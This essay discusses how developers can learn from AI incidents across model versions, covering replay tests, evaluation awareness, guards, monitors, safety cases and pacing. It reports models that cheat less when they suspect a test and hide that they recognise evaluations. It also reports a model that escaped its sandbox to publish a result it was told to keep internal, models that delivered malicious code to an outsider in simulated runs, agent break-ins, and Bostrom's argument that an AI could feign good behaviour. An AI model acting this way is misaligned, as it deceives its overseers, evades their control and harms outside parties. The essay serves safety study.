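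Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on the state of the outside world. A replayed agent may request a file that no longer exists, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools. At first, a model trying to tell a real session from a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only copies of online services.

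Replaying old conversations can still miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it. Users also tended not to ask the old model for things it couldn't do, so the old conversations contain few such requests.

### Models that notice the test

A replay is misleading if the model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

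Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does. peralice tested the effect by adding one line to a tempting task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. With the line, the newer model seems to cheat 87% less than the older one, compared with 40% less without it. This was only one task, but it shows how a replay could exaggerate progress from one model to the next.

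AISI has the same difficulty interpreting its own results. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios resembling the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models said this much more often, so the researchers say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

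Suppose a developer replays an incident 1,000 times with a new model and it never fails. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs. If only the other 40 are good evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't, the limit rises to 7.5%.

Even finding those 40 runs is hard, since a model may not write down that it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in AISI's testing, Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Anthropic also looks for signs of test awareness inside the model. By its measure, this awareness shaped something Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that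 the company gives little idea of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

Replaying ordinary conversations partly solves the problem of models recognising tests, because the conversations look real. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of each kind of traditional test as a test, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations, about the same share as for real conversations. Replaying an incident from a cybersecurity test doesn't have this advantage, because the original situation was also a test.

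### Training to the test

Once a developer has trained a model on old incidents, good results on replays of them may not carry over to new situations, as with replays of old prompt injection attacks. Developers can check this by keeping some incidents out of training. Suppose a developer has 200 past incidents, trains on 150 and holds back 50. If the new model fails in 1% of replays of the first group and 10% of the second, most of the apparent improvement hasn't carried over to similar situations. The held-back incidents also become a less reliable test when developers use them to choose between versions of a model. A developer who tries twenty versions and releases the one with the best score on those incidents has, in effect, trained on them.

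Training on incidents can still help. After a new long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI built tests from the failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures.

### Keeping the safeguards and changing the model

A developer can also improve the system around the model. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that when engineers have only weak evidence that one component is safe, they usually need another component to compensate. One option is a "guard", a simpler device that checks the system as it runs and that engineers can test much more thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI companies' safety plans rely on adjusting the model itself, and compare this to putting a fox in charge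 of the henhouse.

A safeguard can work without detailed knowledge of the system it protects. Reactor operators keep the core within safe limits by watching a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without tracking every detail inside it. Similarly, if an agent has no permission to delete a company's backups, it doesn't matter which model the agent runs on or why it tried to delete them. Restricting permissions in this way preserves the lesson of an incident, much as British railways' TPWS did.

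But a safeguard can become less effective even if it stays the same. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox. The long-running model kept trying for about an hour and found a way out so it could publish a result it had been told to share only inside the company. The sandbox had a good record because earlier models hardly tested it, much as the Ariane software had a good record because it had flown on a less demanding rocket.

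Suppose an old model attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000, and a guard stops 99% of the attempts. One task in 100,000 then ends badly. If the next model makes 13 times as many attempts, 13 tasks in 100,000 end badly. If it is also better at getting past the guard, so that the guard stops only 90% of attempts, the figure rises to 130, compared with 100 for the old model with no guard.

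Replay tests can also help here, because they can test the safeguard instead of the model. OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of the old failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. A developer could repeat this test for each new model.

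A **safety case** is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of design until the system retires, but work on AI safety cases has concentrated on release. Developers could carry a safety case over from one model to the next and record which model each piece of evidence came from, so that staff would know which claims to test again.

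### Statistics that include the version

Developers can keep using old failure data if they record which model it came from and let the calculation allow for the difference. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose treating each retraining or change of policy as a repair, then comparing failures before and after it. Their method needs a record of the model version, the tools and other conditions, along with exposure in units such as hours of work or tool calls. In simplified form:

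expected failures = tasks × basic rate × version factor × conditions factor

A version factor of 0.5 means the new model fails half as often as the old one under the same conditions. The invented figures below show why the conditions need their own factor. In this example, the new model is half as likely to fail at a task, whether short or long, but people now trust it with many more long tasks.

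| Model | Short tasks | Failures | Long tasks | Failures | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900,000 | 90 | 100,000 | 100 | 190 |
| New | 100,000 | 5 | 900,000 | 450 | 455 |

Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the new model is more than twice as bad.

Pan and colleagues had no suitable data on AI agents, so they demonstrated a related calculation using 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Adjusted for mileage, Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's about 14%. Waymo's seemed to fall by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than the Poisson model allows. After correcting for that, the researchers couldn't distinguish its trend from no change.

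The bigger limit is the number of model versions. A billion tasks would establish the failure rates of two models very precisely, but would still give only one example of how the rate changes when a developer replaces a model. Even if none of ten replacements in a row more than doubled the failure rate, we couldn't rule out a one in four chance that the next one would.

Pan and colleagues also warn that evidence "expires" when the model, its tools or its source documents change. That makes sense when the evidence is used to claim that the current system is safe. The old figures are still useful for estimating how much such changes usually matter, if someone kept the exposure data.

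### Matching old incidents to new products

Public incident collections mostly lack that data, but a company can still search them for failures that might happen to its own product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system for doing this, built from 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products.

It describes every product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the industry, the users and the kind of output. It scores each incident by adding up the features it shares with the new product, giving some more weight than others, and adding a measure of how similar the two written descriptions are. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, with suggestions of how something similar could go wrong in the new product.

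Six of the eight features concern how people use a product rather than the technology inside it. RiskLens therefore suits incidents whose lessons don't depend on a particular model, like the one in which an administrator gives an agent too much access.

The judge preferred RiskLens's choices to a generic alternative's 86.2% of the time. For products from the following twenty months, the figure was 85.3%, so the matching rules hadn't gone out of date. After 21 people tried the system, the researchers added 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The expanded version won 91.4% of comparisons, under criteria revised to reflect the testers' feedback.

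These win rates are less impressive than they sound, because the judge was a language model. The researchers checked a sample of its decisions against human ones, but they had also trained the ranking on relevance scores from a language model, GPT-4o. The win rates show that RiskLens is good at finding incidents that a language model rates as relevant. Nobody has yet tested whether companies that use it have fewer failures.

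### Waiting before the next model

The remaining method is to replace models more slowly, which gives people longer to learn from each one. In the last section's example, a developer took 50 days to correct a fault in a model that served for 60, so the correction prevented only 1,000 failures. If the model had stayed in service for 120 days, the same correction would have prevented 7,000.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

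The 2026 break-ins give a rough idea of how long such a wait needs to be. OpenAI needed almost eight weeks from the first sign of trouble, and Anthropic's slowest discovery took about seven months. A 14-day wait would have been too short for either company, and a 90-day wait would have been long enough only for OpenAI. A wait also helps mainly if people use it to look for problems, which Anthropic did only after OpenAI's disclosure.

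David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That is a fair concern about a law proposed by a leading developer, although the wait would most affect companies with the strongest models.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think Anthropic's six-week training delay achieves very little. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), they estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate is for a delay by one company, not a legally required delay for all of them. It also leaves out what people might learn during the delay, which could make it worthwhile.

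### How far to rely on trial and error

Waiting makes sense only if using a model teaches people something they couldn't have worked out beforehand. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that nobody can predict most of the dangers of a new technology. He called a rule against trying anything until someone has proved it safe "trial without error", and argued that it also prevents people from learning how to make the technology safer. He preferred many small trials, whose errors would be small too, and the resilience to recover from surprises. He accepted prevention for dangers that people understand well.

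De Havilland's engineers tested the Comet airliner for metal fatigue but missed the problem that caused its crashes. Other manufacturers used what the crashes revealed to build safer jets.

OpenAI makes a similar case for releasing AI gradually, which it calls "iterative deployment". Its existing tests had missed the long-running model's behaviour. Only a limited group inside the company was using the model, so staff could pause it, improve the safeguards and restore access within weeks. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

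The same episode shows how hard it can be to undo even a trivial error. The model had published a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest credit it. The release did no harm, but OpenAI couldn't have taken back a dangerous result either. What OpenAI learned from this trial also hadn't protected it in another. On 20 July 2026, the day it published its account, its investigators connected other agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

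In the book, Wildavsky discusses two conditions for learning by trial that the philosopher Robert Goodin had set when writing about nuclear power. People need good reason to expect that errors will be small, and they must be able to recognise and correct them straight away. Most AI failures so far have met the first condition, but the 2026 break-ins fell well short of the second.

Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, is concerned with failures that can't meet either. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he wrote that with disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." If each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over twenty generations would be about 18%. Twenty generations without a disaster would be little comfort, because that record couldn't rule out a risk of even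 13% per generation.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) adds a reason why experience might mislead people. Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless vehicles and other AI systems have accidents, and the smarter ones have fewer, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. But a smart enough AI with harmful aims would behave well while it was weak, so that people wouldn't correct it. Good behaviour would then be no evidence of safety, since a safe AI would behave well too. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of harmful aims should still think so after years of good behaviour.

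The agents of 2026 don't look much like this. They left long records of what they were doing, and many wrote openly about breaking the rules, which is some evidence that those models weren't carefully hiding their behavior. But a model that cheats in 34% of runs, and in 7% when told it is being tested, already fits part of Bostrom's description, whatever the reason for the difference.

Wildavsky's approach works well for failures that are visible and that people can recover from, which include nearly all recorded incidents. It offers no protection against a first failure so severe that people cannot recover from it. Experience can help with such failures only if smaller ones give warning of them.

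### Whether small failures warn of large ones

Nuclear precursor analysis estimates how close an event came to disaster based on which protections remained. With AI, one of those protections is often the model's inability to finish what it started. Developers deliberately remove that protection when they make a more capable model.

Suppose a model tries to break into other systems in 10% of tempting situations and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, or one situation in 1,000. If its successor tries just as often but succeeds in half its attempts, break-ins will occur in one situation in 20, fifty times as often as before. Counting all the first model's attempts would have revealed this danger, but counting only its successes would have given little warning.

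In AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-5.5's record is not very reassuring, because its reasoning for holding back mostly mentioned practical obstacles, rather than that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. The same was true of the reasoning Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 gave when they held back, though Opus 4.8 attempted the attack in 8% of runs and Mythos 5 in 60%. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such obstacles may partly explain why attacks became more common as models became more capable.

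This is a promising way to find precursors, but the researchers tested all these models after the July incident, so nobody used GPT-5.5's reasoning to predict what its successors would do. GPT-6 Astra also wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tools' replies were fake, and it might behave differently if it took them to be real. More capable models also don't always behave worse, since Opus 5 made the attempt in only 1% of runs.

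AISI also had a more conventional near miss. During a test that a configuration error had made impossible to complete, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but according to The Decoder, it might have worked against weaker defences.

People also have to act on precursors. Anthropic says its earlier model safety reports described both of the model faults behind its 2026 break-ins. As with Davis-Besse, somebody had written the problem down before the more serious event.

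Some new abilities will come with no such warning. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that traditional risk assessment assumes people can list most of the ways a system could fail, which is a poor assumption for AI that works in open-ended settings. Past incidents can't fill the gaps in that list if earlier models never tried anything similar.

Testers can look for some of these failures by removing an obstacle. If an older model gave up because it couldn't obtain a password, they can give it a fake one in a simulation and see whether it carries on. That would show what its successor might do after learning to get passwords by itself. An ability such as working towards a goal for weeks is much harder to simulate, because testers can't give it to a model that lacks it.
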